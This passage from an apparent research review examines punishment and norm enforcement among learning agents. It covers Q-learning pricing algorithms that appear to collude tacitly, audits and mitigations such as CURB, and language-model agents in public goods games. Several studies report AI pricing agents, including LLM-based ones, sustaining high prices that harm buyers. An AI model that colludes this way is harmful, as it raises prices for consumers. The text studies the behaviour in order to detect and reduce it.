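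The theory is partly a criticism of models like those of Köster and Vinitsky, whose results can depend heavily on numbers that the modeller chooses. In the berry world, for example, removing the 35-point reward would turn the punisher's gain of 15 into a loss of 20. But the theory starts with agents that have already absorbed a culture, so it explains less about how enforcement first arises. Leibo and colleagues offer two of its main predictions, that established norms persist and that newcomers adopt them, as conjectures.

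An assessor could also use the definition to identify a group's norms without knowing what they are for, by comparing how often different behaviours are punished. Vinitsky and colleagues did this in Allelopathic Harvest by estimating how much more likely an agent was to be hit if it had planted nothing, or the second most common colour, than if it had planted the dominant one. A large gap indicates that the group is enforcing the dominant colour, but an assessor would have to compare the group's rewards with and without enforcement to find out whether the norm does any good.

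## Testing whether pricing algorithms really punish

The agents in the last two sections punished because a designer rewarded them for punishing or gave them a formula that made them punish. The best-known claim that agents learned to punish without such help is about simulated sellers. In their markets, the norm is to keep prices high, a seller violates it by undercutting its rival, and the punishment is a period of low prices.

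Economists call this collusion, but they disagree about what the word covers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, under which firms collude only if they reward one another for keeping to a high price and punish departures from it. Other researchers apply the word to any price above the competitive level, because high prices harm buyers whatever strategies produce them. Buyers have no say in this norm, and better enforcement leaves them worse off. In the market described below, perfect enforcement would raise each seller's profit by 51 per cent and reduce the share of customers who buy anything from 94 to 73 per cent.

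### A forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products that cost 1 to make. In every round, the sellers simultaneously choose one of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Sellers that cared only about the current round would each charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

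Each seller is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95. It remembers only the two prices from the last round, so it distinguishes 225 situations (15 × 15) and estimates the value of each of the 15 prices in each. It starts by choosing prices at random and explores less over time. Training ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds, which takes between about 400,000 and several million rounds.

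Across 1,000 training sessions, the sellers finished with an average of 85 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought. Groups of three obtained 64 per cent, and groups of four 56 per cent. Nobody had instructed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round to whatever would earn it the most in that round, then let it return to its learned strategy. The other seller cut its own price in response, and both prices climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it.

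Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern as punishment followed by forgiveness. They give several reasons:

- After a small forced cut, both sellers went even lower before they recovered. A system that simply drifted back to its resting point would have no reason to move further away first.
- The seller that had made the cut also charged a low price in the next round. This would have been a poor choice unless its rival was about to retaliate.
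- Learning settings that produced harsher retaliation also produced higher profits (a correlation of 0.76).
- High profits depended on patience and memory. At δ = 0.35, sellers obtained only 16 per cent of the extra profit, and the gaps between the listed prices could account for 12 points of that. Sellers without memory also priced almost competitively.

None of the sellers learned grim trigger, which would soon have left them stuck at low prices while they were still exploring.

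### Why the price pattern is weak evidence

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price increases also set off price wars. A seller that benefits from high prices has no obvious reason to retaliate when its rival charges more. Some of their algorithms even settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from those. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can include such behaviour, since a penal code may punish any departure from the agreed path. But it does not resemble the usual account of how human cartels work.

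The response to price rises also depends on the learning method. The deep-learning seller in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) lowered its price after a rival's price cut and raised it after a rival's price increase. Its price settled about 12 per cent above the competitive level.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same drop and return. Win-stay lose-shift in the prisoner's dilemma illustrates how the pattern can mislead. Its single round of mutual defection looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but with the standard payoffs it is too short to deter. In a version of the market with only two prices, den Boer and colleagues also found that a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria.

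### How prices can stay high without a threat

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners with no memory of past moves, which therefore cannot retaliate. Each of two agents can keep 2 dollars or put them into a pot, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the agents share it equally. Keeping the money always earns more, but when g was large the agents cooperated most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza call the cause spontaneous coupling:

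1. While both cooperate, each agent's estimate for cooperating stays high. Occasional experiments with defection also pay well, because the partner is still cooperating.
2. One agent switches to defection and its partner soon follows. Both now earn little, so their estimates for defecting fall.
3. The agents rarely try cooperating during this phase, so their estimates for it remain close to the old, high value. Once the estimates for defecting fall below that value, both agents return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

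Banchio and Mantegazza analysed a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates. In this approximation, cooperation can persist if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 67 per cent for g = 1.8 and 18 per cent for g = 1.2. Cooperation disappears if the agents update their estimates for all actions at the same speed.

Spontaneous coupling probably does not explain all of Calvano and colleagues' result, since their sellers priced almost competitively when they had no memory. The comparison is imperfect, though, because exploration faded out in Calvano and colleagues' market but stayed constant in Banchio and Mantegazza's model.

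John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes also traced high prices to how algorithms update their estimates. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the seller charged. As den Boer and colleagues report, prices became competitive when the algorithm also took account of what other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the important difference was how the algorithms explored. An algorithm with very high initial estimates explores mechanically, trying each price in turn as its estimates fall. Calvano and colleagues maintain that sellers that explore at random learn genuine collusion, even if they update only one estimate at a time.

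More exploration might make markets more competitive, but owners may not choose enough of it. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) let the owners of two memoryless Q-learners choose the exploration rates. In simulations, owners tended to choose higher rates than were best for their joint profit, because an algorithm that explored more could exploit one that explored less. But Conjeaud proved that in every equilibrium of this choice, both owners still earn more than the competitive payoff.

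*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026; first released in 2025) derives conditions for high prices both with and without punishment. Its model has sellers that remember the last round's prices and stop exploring after a set time. Suppose their estimates of each price's value start at zero, and every seller charges the same high price throughout exploration. That price then has a positive estimate, while the untried prices remain at zero. The sellers keep charging the high price because they never learn that undercutting would be more profitable.

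The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration can determine which price lasts. The proof shows that lock-in can happen, but gives little idea of how often. With two sellers and 15 prices, the probability that both choose the high price in the first round is only 1 in 225, and they must then keep choosing it until exploration ends.

Chica and colleagues also identified final estimates that lead sellers to use either grim trigger or a strategy under which prices gradually rise. Grim trigger is an equilibrium between patient sellers, but charging the high price whatever the rival does generally is not, because the rival would gain by undercutting. Either of these can produce the same high price, so an assessor has to examine the strategies the sellers learned.

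### What happens with a new rival

A firm would probably train its algorithm in a simulation before using it, because charging random prices in a real market is expensive. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network learners reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learners in some runs. A new rival may still behave differently from the one the algorithm trained against.

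*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) paired sellers from separate training runs in a version of the market with 20 prices. During training, the sellers had obtained between 70 and 87 per cent of the extra profit from monopoly pricing. When they faced a new rival without further learning, prices fell to the competitive level on average, because the sellers had overfitted to their training partners' strategies. Further learning restored much of the profit, but took too long to be practical in a real market.

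Prices stayed high after the change of rival in some versions where each seller could see only its own last price. These sellers could not react directly to a rival's price cut, so ordinary retaliation cannot have kept their prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) likewise found that algorithms can learn to punish in ways that do not depend on the rival's actions, and called this self-punishment. A regulator therefore cannot rule out collusive pricing by checking that an algorithm does not use competitors' prices.

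### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran several of these tests, along with new ones, on one set of sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 2 million rounds each, then froze the strategies so that the sellers no longer learned or explored. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. This is consistent with the original result, because sellers that raise prices two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level earn about 87 per cent of the extra profit they would make at that level.

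An assessor could use the same procedure on other learned strategies:

1. Force price changes in both directions. After a cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. After a rise to the monopoly price, it did so in 960.
2. Test each seller against scripted opponents, including one that really punishes. The test must start at a cooperative price, or a grim trigger opponent will treat the opening price as a defection. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut grim trigger within four rounds and never returned to cooperation.
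3. Repeat the price-cut test with random strategies. Random pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, after an average of 14 rounds. Trained pairs returned in 99 per cent of trials, after an average of five.
4. Write punishing strategies by hand in the same kind of table that the sellers use. Both a forgiving rule and grim trigger worked as intended, so the format did not prevent the sellers from learning to punish.
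5. Pair sellers from different training runs. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.
6. Calculate each seller's best response to its partner's frozen strategy. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5 per cent.

The random strategies show why a return to high prices is weak evidence of forgiveness. Once two strategies are frozen, the last round's prices determine the next ones. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so play must eventually settle on a fixed pair or a repeating cycle. In 89 per cent of the trained pairs of strategies, play reached the same fixed pair or cycle from every starting point. After any temporary shock, whatever its cause, these strategies therefore return to their old prices.

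Calvano and colleagues found the same property in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it to mean that the sellers could restart cooperation after any deviation. The return to high prices fits both interpretations. Their argument about small price cuts is not decisive either, because prices set from a table with a separate entry for each situation need not return by the shortest route.

The best-response calculation tests deterrence more directly than the original test, in which the seller cuts its price once and then resumes its old strategy. In the audit, the price cut gained the seller 0.035 at first and then lost it 0.208 on average. But a seller that plans ahead can choose its later prices to exploit its partner's reactions. The same problem arose with tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6, which deters permanent defection but not alternation between defection and cooperation.

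Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the most profitable plan for each seller by treating its partner's frozen strategy as part of the environment. The seller then faces a single-agent problem with 225 states, which dynamic programming solves exactly. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and only one pair had two sellers doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the retaliation deters a simple price cut but not the best deviation. In their view, prices stay high because the sellers stop exploring before they discover how to profit from lowering them.

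### What defenders of the original reading can answer

Some of the audit's tests are stronger evidence than others. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that retaliation against price rises is compatible with a penal code. Real punishers could also fail the test that pairs them with new partners. Two grim trigger sellers that expect different prices would each treat the other's normal price as a defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso partly addressed this by matching sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index was still only 0.138. But two sellers with the same target price may have learned incompatible ways of returning to it.

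The test against grim trigger has a similar weakness. A seller gets most of its late training near the prices it settled on with its partner, so its response to a different cooperative price may be largely untrained. The test shows that the seller has not learned a general rule for dealing with punishers, but the seller might still respond to punishment by its own partner.

The best-response result is harder to answer because it conflicts with the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that both sellers were playing best responses along the usual path of prices in about half of their sessions. When sellers were not, they lost only 0.2 per cent on average, and the study concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting a trained seller. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the original calculation considered only a single price change, after which the seller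 returned to its own strategy.

Differences in training may explain part of the gap. The audit restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 rounds and stopped training after 2 million rounds, whether or not the strategies had settled. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5 to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely. Defenders could test a large number of pairs trained under the original rule, but only a gain close to zero would support their reading.

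Defenders can also point to the effects of patience and memory, which the audit did not vary. High prices nearly disappear when sellers become impatient or lose their memory, and it is not obvious why this would happen if those prices resulted only from a failure to explore. However, Calvano and colleagues found that profits rose slightly again as δ approached zero, where a threat of future punishment should have no effect. They attributed the rise to a change in the effective speed of learning.

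The best evidence that Q-learners can learn real punishment comes from simpler markets, where researchers can read the strategy directly. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned win-stay lose-shift. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used the same algorithm in a market with six possible prices, from 0 to 5, and no production costs. Sixty buyers each buy from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 4, and sellers with equal prices share the buyers.

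If both sellers charge 4, each earns 120 a round. A seller that undercuts at 3 earns 180, but the algorithm then charges 1 in the next round. If the undercutter also charges 1, each earns 30 and both return to 4. The punishment deters undercutting if

120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ,

which requires δ to be at least 2/3. The market continued after each round with probability 0.95, so the punishment was more than sufficient, and repeating the deviation would not have helped. This algorithm carries a simple rule that works against its own copies and makes undercutting unprofitable for other opponents too.

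An effective punishment rule does not guarantee high prices when people decide whether to use it. Normann and colleagues let human participants choose in each game whether to adopt the algorithm. Some undercut it, others overrode its recommendations, and adoption declined as they gained experience. By the final game, prices were lower than in a market where participants had no algorithm.

The number of possible prices may account for some of the disagreement. In the audit, with training length held constant, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. More prices give the sellers more situations to learn about, so the same amount of training leaves more of each strategy untrained. Calvano and colleagues trained their sellers for longer, and with 100 prices the sellers still earned 70 per cent of the extra profit. It is therefore unclear how much coordination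 would weaken if training time increased with the number of prices.

### Discouraging retaliation

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proposes a training method called CURB that penalizes retaliation. CURB compares the prices a seller charges after its rival cuts its price with those it charges after the rival cooperates. During training, any price below the recent median counts as a cut. CURB measures the difference between the two price distributions by their total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each price.

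Suppose a seller chooses between one high price and one low price. It charges the high price 90 per cent of the time after cooperation but only 20 per cent of the time after a price cut. The distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. CURB multiplies this by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the seller's reward in every round. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.14, which is more than the 0.115 a round that monopoly pricing adds to a seller's profit in Calvano and colleagues' market.

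Sivachandran and Paleja proved that if λ is large enough, two sellers cannot settle on an equilibrium that relies on punishment. The proof does not guarantee competitive prices, because two sellers that ignore each other could both charge the monopoly price forever. CURB therefore also adds to the training data artificial experiences in which a seller cuts its price and its rival does not retaliate.

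In Calvano and colleagues' market, CURB with λ = 0.2 reduced a profit-based collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003. With three sellers, it took λ = 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. CURB also worked when sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion among sellers that used neural networks.

Sivachandran and Paleja assume that punishment sustains the high prices, the claim the audit disputes. Their tests of the method's two parts do not clearly support either side. On its own, the penalty on retaliation only partly reduced collusion, so the threat of punishment may not fully explain the high prices. The artificial experiences had little effect on their own, although they gave the sellers evidence that undercutting pays. Real retaliation during training may have cancelled out that evidence.

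CURB would also be difficult to introduce. Its penalty applies to any systematic reaction to a rival's price cut, including ordinary price matching to keep customers. A seller's owner would have little reason to adopt a method that lowers profits, so a regulator would probably have to require it and inspect the training.

If coordination depends on particular pairs, regulators could instead disrupt it by encouraging new sellers to enter or requiring firms to retrain their algorithms, but the effect might be temporary. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners and let them keep learning, the sellers' share of the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then rose quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore think it is more important for regulators to target coordination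 between firms over how they design their algorithms.

### Sellers built on language models

Language models also set collusive prices in simulations, according to Normann and colleagues, who cite a 2024 paper by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. Researchers have since begun to examine whether these models account for the risk of a price war and respond to past prices as they would under a punishment strategy. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to its own experiments and also considers penalties from a regulator.

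One of its interventions draws on Harrington's model of a cartel that risks detection. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price the cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same however large the overcharge. The cartel charges less when damages rise with the price or when detection is more likely. This form of punishment targets the high prices themselves, so a regulator could use it without first proving that the sellers retaliate against one another.

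The explanations for Q-learners may not apply to language models. A model whose parameters stay fixed while it sets prices does not adapt them to its rival or build up the correlated estimates that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. It may instead have learned about price wars from human writing. Two copies of the same model may also share expectations that help them coordinate, so tests should include sellers based on other models.

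Assessors can test language-model sellers with forced price changes, scripted opponents and new partners. They usually can't compute an exact best response, because the model may react to a long history of prices and to the wording of its instructions. An assessor could instead train a new learner against the fixed model and measure whether it earns more by undercutting. A profitable deviation would show that the model's retaliation does not fully deter undercutting, even if the model's output cites fear of a price war as the reason for keeping prices high. If the learner found no such deviation, that would be weaker evidence that retaliation works, since the learner might have missed one.

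## Peer punishment among language-model agents

A language model can play a social dilemma without training in the game. A program writes the rules and the results of earlier rounds into a prompt, and the model answers with a move. The model's parameters don't change during play, so it can adapt only to what appears in its context window, the text it receives before each move. Its readiness to cooperate or punish comes from its earlier training, mostly on human writing.

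A reinforcement learner stops punishing if punishing lowers its reward, but a language model with fixed parameters is not under this pressure. A language model can also punish free-riders from the first round, because its training text describes people who do so. This training also makes its behaviour harder to interpret, since a model that contributes more after a penalty may be responding to the penalty or imitating a cooperative person.

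### The human benchmark

The standard comparison for language-model agents is a set of experiments on people by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, published in 2000 and 2002. In a later version by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, four people play ten rounds. Each receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each token, while the group gains 0.6 overall. After seeing one another's contributions, players can spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent takes 3 from the target.

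A player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 12 better off than by contributing them, so the others must spend more than four tokens between them on punishment to make free-riding unprofitable. People do punish, although the game has a known last round and so nobody should if everyone cares only about their own tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives average human contributions in the final round as 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. Punishment is less effective in societies where people also punish high contributors, and Herrmann and colleagues found that how much they do this varies widely between societies.

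### Adding a punishment stage

Teo ran this game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. The six ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. At every size, agents contributed slightly less in the final round if the game included a punishment stage. The drop ranged from 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas people contributed about 12 tokens more with punishment.

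Part of the contrast comes from how the agents played without punishment. Human contributions decline over the ten rounds, but the models' stayed level or rose, so there was no decline for punishment to prevent. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 15.6 tokens without punishment, so it could not have gained 12. The largest model ended at 8.0, which left more room to improve, but it contributed 7.5 with punishment.

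At three of the six model sizes, the agents also punished the wrong players, giving more punishment to those who contributed more. The largest model tended to punish low contributors. Human free-riders sometimes punish contributors in revenge, but the models' punishments had almost no correlation with those they had received a round earlier. Teo suggests that the models target the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, from the first round onwards. This fits two of the three sizes, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round and only later began punishing high contributors more.

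Teo then gave the same sanction four different labels to test whether the word "punishment" itself had caused the result. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

| Model size (parameters) | No punishment stage | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
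| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

No label consistently produced higher or lower contributions than the others, so the harshness of the word does not explain the drop. But the choice of label could affect contributions more than adding the punishment stage did. With the 14-billion-parameter model, contributions were 4.8 tokens lower under "points" than under "punishment", while adding a punishment stage labelled "deduction" lowered them by only 2.2. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed more with a "fee" than with no sanction. Punishment therefore lowered contributions at every model size under "deduction", the wording in Teo's main comparison, but not under every wording.

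Two features of the set-up may have weakened the punishment. The program that read the agents' answers counted any answer it could not interpret as a decision not to punish, so some intended penalties never happened. The contribution prompts that Teo reproduces also mention neither the punishment stage nor any penalties received. If agents in the punishment condition saw the same text, they could have noticed a penalty only as an unexplained fall in earnings. Human participants, by contrast, knew before they chose a contribution that free-riding might be punished.

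### Choosing a group with sanctions

In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants repeatedly chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, and nearly all eventually chose the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens to contribute per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token either to give another member one token or to take three away from that member.

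| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
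| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last five rows are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the four conventional models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may undermine cooperation. Among the three versions of o3-mini, however, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The evidence on this point is thin because the high-effort version and o1-preview each played only one game.

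Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards in this game only move tokens from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four. High-effort o3-mini contributed enough to earn an average of about 47.5 tokens a round, but it earned 37. Punishment therefore destroyed the other 10.5, more than the 7.5 that the group had gained by contributing.

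Llama's high contributions apparently did not depend on the threat of punishment, and the size of the penalty seems to have mattered little. Llama contributed 18.8 when each token spent on punishment took away one token instead of three, and 18.5 when taking away three tokens cost the punisher three tokens instead of one. Both figures are almost the same as the original 18.7, though each comes from a single run.

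One o1-mini agent did react to punishment, by leaving the sanctioning group. It had joined that group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that it finished the round with a loss of 10.7. It then moved to the sanction-free group, contributed nothing, and in later rounds cited the loss as a reason to stay. Fowler's objection to Boyd and Richerson applies here, because punishment has little effect on an agent that can decline to take part.

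### Rules agreed by vote and rules found by search

The deliberating agents in *Internal vs. External* never proposed costly peer punishment, but in 29 of the 30 runs they adopted administrative penalties, such as a 5 per cent deduction for contributing too little. The simulation did not enforce these penalties. The agents read the rule in their prompts and decided whether to comply.

Only ten of the 30 runs used a public goods game with an explicit punishment action. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, received 10 tokens a round, and the pot grew by half before the remaining players shared it. The agents started with no rules. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player, and each agent could also propose up to two amendments for a majority vote.

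The alternative was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote sets of rules over 30 iterations and kept those that did best in simulated games. The resulting rules required each agent to contribute all 10 tokens, announce this to the others, and spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less. An agent that contributes nothing saves 7.5 tokens, but three punishers together take away 9, which is enough to deter it.

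Groups with the evolved rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combined wealth and survival and subtracted points for punishment. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.376, and groups without rules scored 0.336. *Internal vs. External* attributes much of this difference to punishment. But its appendix records no spending on punishment in any public goods run, so the agents may have just obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. An unused threat of punishment can still deter defection, as it does between two grim trigger players. Testing the evolved rules without the punishment clause would show whether the threat had that effect here.

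The search may also have been prompted more strongly towards punishment than the agents were. Its instructions explained free-riding, listed the punishing action, and gave the scoring formula. The fixed text of the prompt asking agents to propose amendments mentioned none of these, although the agents had read about punishment in the game's rules. The comparison therefore does not establish that self-governing agents are reluctant to punish one another.

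When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, contributing destroyed tokens, but agents with the evolved rules kept contributing. They scored 0.477, below the 0.513 of groups without rules and the 0.536 of groups that wrote their own rules. This resembles Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can enforce harmful behaviour, but here the agents obeyed a harmful rule without any punishment.

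### Selection across generations

Punishment can also change a population whose members do not learn from it, if agents with low payoffs disappear or copy more successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. The richer half survived to the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In one version, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources.

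The option to punish raised the average final resources of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, lowered those of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and made little difference to GPT-4o agents. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters and Claude's in 0.06 per cent, or about four times in roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The prompt warned every agent that others might punish it, which could have deterred selfishness. But Claude's results also varied greatly between runs. Without punishment, cooperation developed in three runs and failed in two, apparently depending on how generous the first generation happened to be. With only five runs in each condition, the difference punishment made could be due to luck.

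Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies directly. Eight agents based on Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, met in groups of four to share restaurant bills equally, so each had a reason to order the expensive meal. The prompt assigned each agent a strategy:

- a moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and anyone who fails to punish
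- a cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes only defectors
- an easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes
- a reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it.

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and could switch to the other's strategy. A formula set the probability of switching at 73 per cent if the other agent was one point ahead and 95 per cent if it was three points ahead. When the prompt did not specify how much punishment reduced the payoffs of the punisher and the target, reluctant cooperators took over. When punishment reduced the target's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, moralists and cooperator-punishers took over instead.

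This matches Boyd and Richerson's predictions, but the language model contributed little to the result, because it followed its assigned strategies almost perfectly and the formula determined which of them spread. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a metanorm described in its prompt, but not that it would adopt one unprompted. Each of the six conditions had only one run.

### Why the results differ

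The choice of model clearly matters, since the same game produced average contributions of 5.4 tokens with o1-mini and 18.7 with Llama. It is less clear whether reasoning ability causes the difference, because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept its community going longer than six other models in a simulated fishery with fast-growing stocks. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not carry over to current models.

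Other text in the prompt can change behaviour as much as the rules of the game. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Some groups had first played shorter games in which defecting was the rational choice, and received written lessons from them. These groups earned 153.6 tokens on average, against 211.7 for groups that started fresh. Groups that played the same earlier games but received only neutral advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1, so it was the content of the lessons that lowered the payoffs, not the experience of playing.

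Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send each other one-word messages. Contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Higher contributions increase a group's earnings before punishment, so the agents must have lost much more to punishment when they could communicate. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents who signalled cooperation became targets. When the multiplier was raised to 4, groups with messages contributed everything and earned more, but each token then returned its full value to the contributor, so the game was no longer a social dilemma. Since every version of the game allowed punishment, the experiment cannot show whether punishment raised contributions.

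The effect of communication can also be mistaken for an effect of punishment. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested groups in which one agent, the manager, could punish and reward the rest. Grok 3 agents contributed in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in every case with one. But the groups with managers could also talk, and in a separate test communication alone had raised Grok's contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent, so the manager's powers can explain only a small part of the change.

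Visible payoffs may also influence how agents behave, because a model that reads the standard rules of a public goods game may recognise it and reproduce what it has read about such games. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues therefore withheld the payoff formula from agents in a simulated fishery, who had to infer from their catches how fishing affected the stock. Agents could also give up some of their own payoff to punish others, learn how successful their peers had been, and vote on a shared norm.

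With simple rule-based agents, switching off punishment after 15 rounds made the fishery collapse faster. Gupta and colleagues did not repeat this test with language models, but removed social learning and voting instead. Communities with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only social learning lasted 18, and those with only voting lasted 27. An agreed norm seems to have helped more than copying successful peers, but it is unknown whether punishment helped enforce it.

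Agents that respond badly to punishment can still form a cooperative population if selection removes the defectors. But Gemini's decline suggests that selection probably cannot prevent the decline of a model that punishes indiscriminately. We should therefore not expect results from populations under selection to match those from a fixed group of agents.

### Separating learning from role-play

The simplest safeguard is a version of the game that is identical except that nobody can punish. Teo included one, as did Gupta and colleagues for their rule-based agents, but Madmoun and Lahlou did not. Comparing the two versions measures the total effect of the punishment stage, but it cannot show whether agents respond to penalties or to the mention of punishment in the prompt.

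Researchers can separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of its wording by changing one and keeping the other the same. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the penalty, and Teo changed the wording. An agent that weighs penalties should react to a change in the penalty but not to a change in wording. Llama barely reacted to the size of the penalty, and Qwen reacted erratically to the penalty's name, so neither behaved like an agent that had learned to avoid punishment.

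Teo concludes that the largest Qwen model retrieves a response suited to the type of game instead of working one out, and Teo's other tests support this. When told what the others would contribute, the model matched them about as closely as people do, but it did not match them from round to round. It contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it usually did not contribute less when told that a round was the last. Teo's conclusion may apply only to smaller models, since more capable models did defect in the final round in a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that Teo cites.

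The agents' written reasoning is weaker evidence. Madmoun and Lahlou classified 83 per cent of the reasoning from groups with neutral advice as generic or role-play, compared with 20 per cent from groups with strategic lessons. Yet the groups with neutral advice earned more. Generic reasoning can therefore accompany good results, and an agent that refers to past events in detail may not have learned the right thing from them.

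A stronger test would rerun a language model from exactly the same point in a game, which researchers cannot do with human participants. They could take the record of a game, change only the line that reports whether the agent received a penalty, and compare its next contributions over many repetitions. Any consistent difference would be an effect of the penalty. They could then penalise high contributors instead of low ones. An agent that learns from penalties should contribute less, while one playing a cooperative character would probably contribute as much as before.

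## False reports and corrupt enforcers

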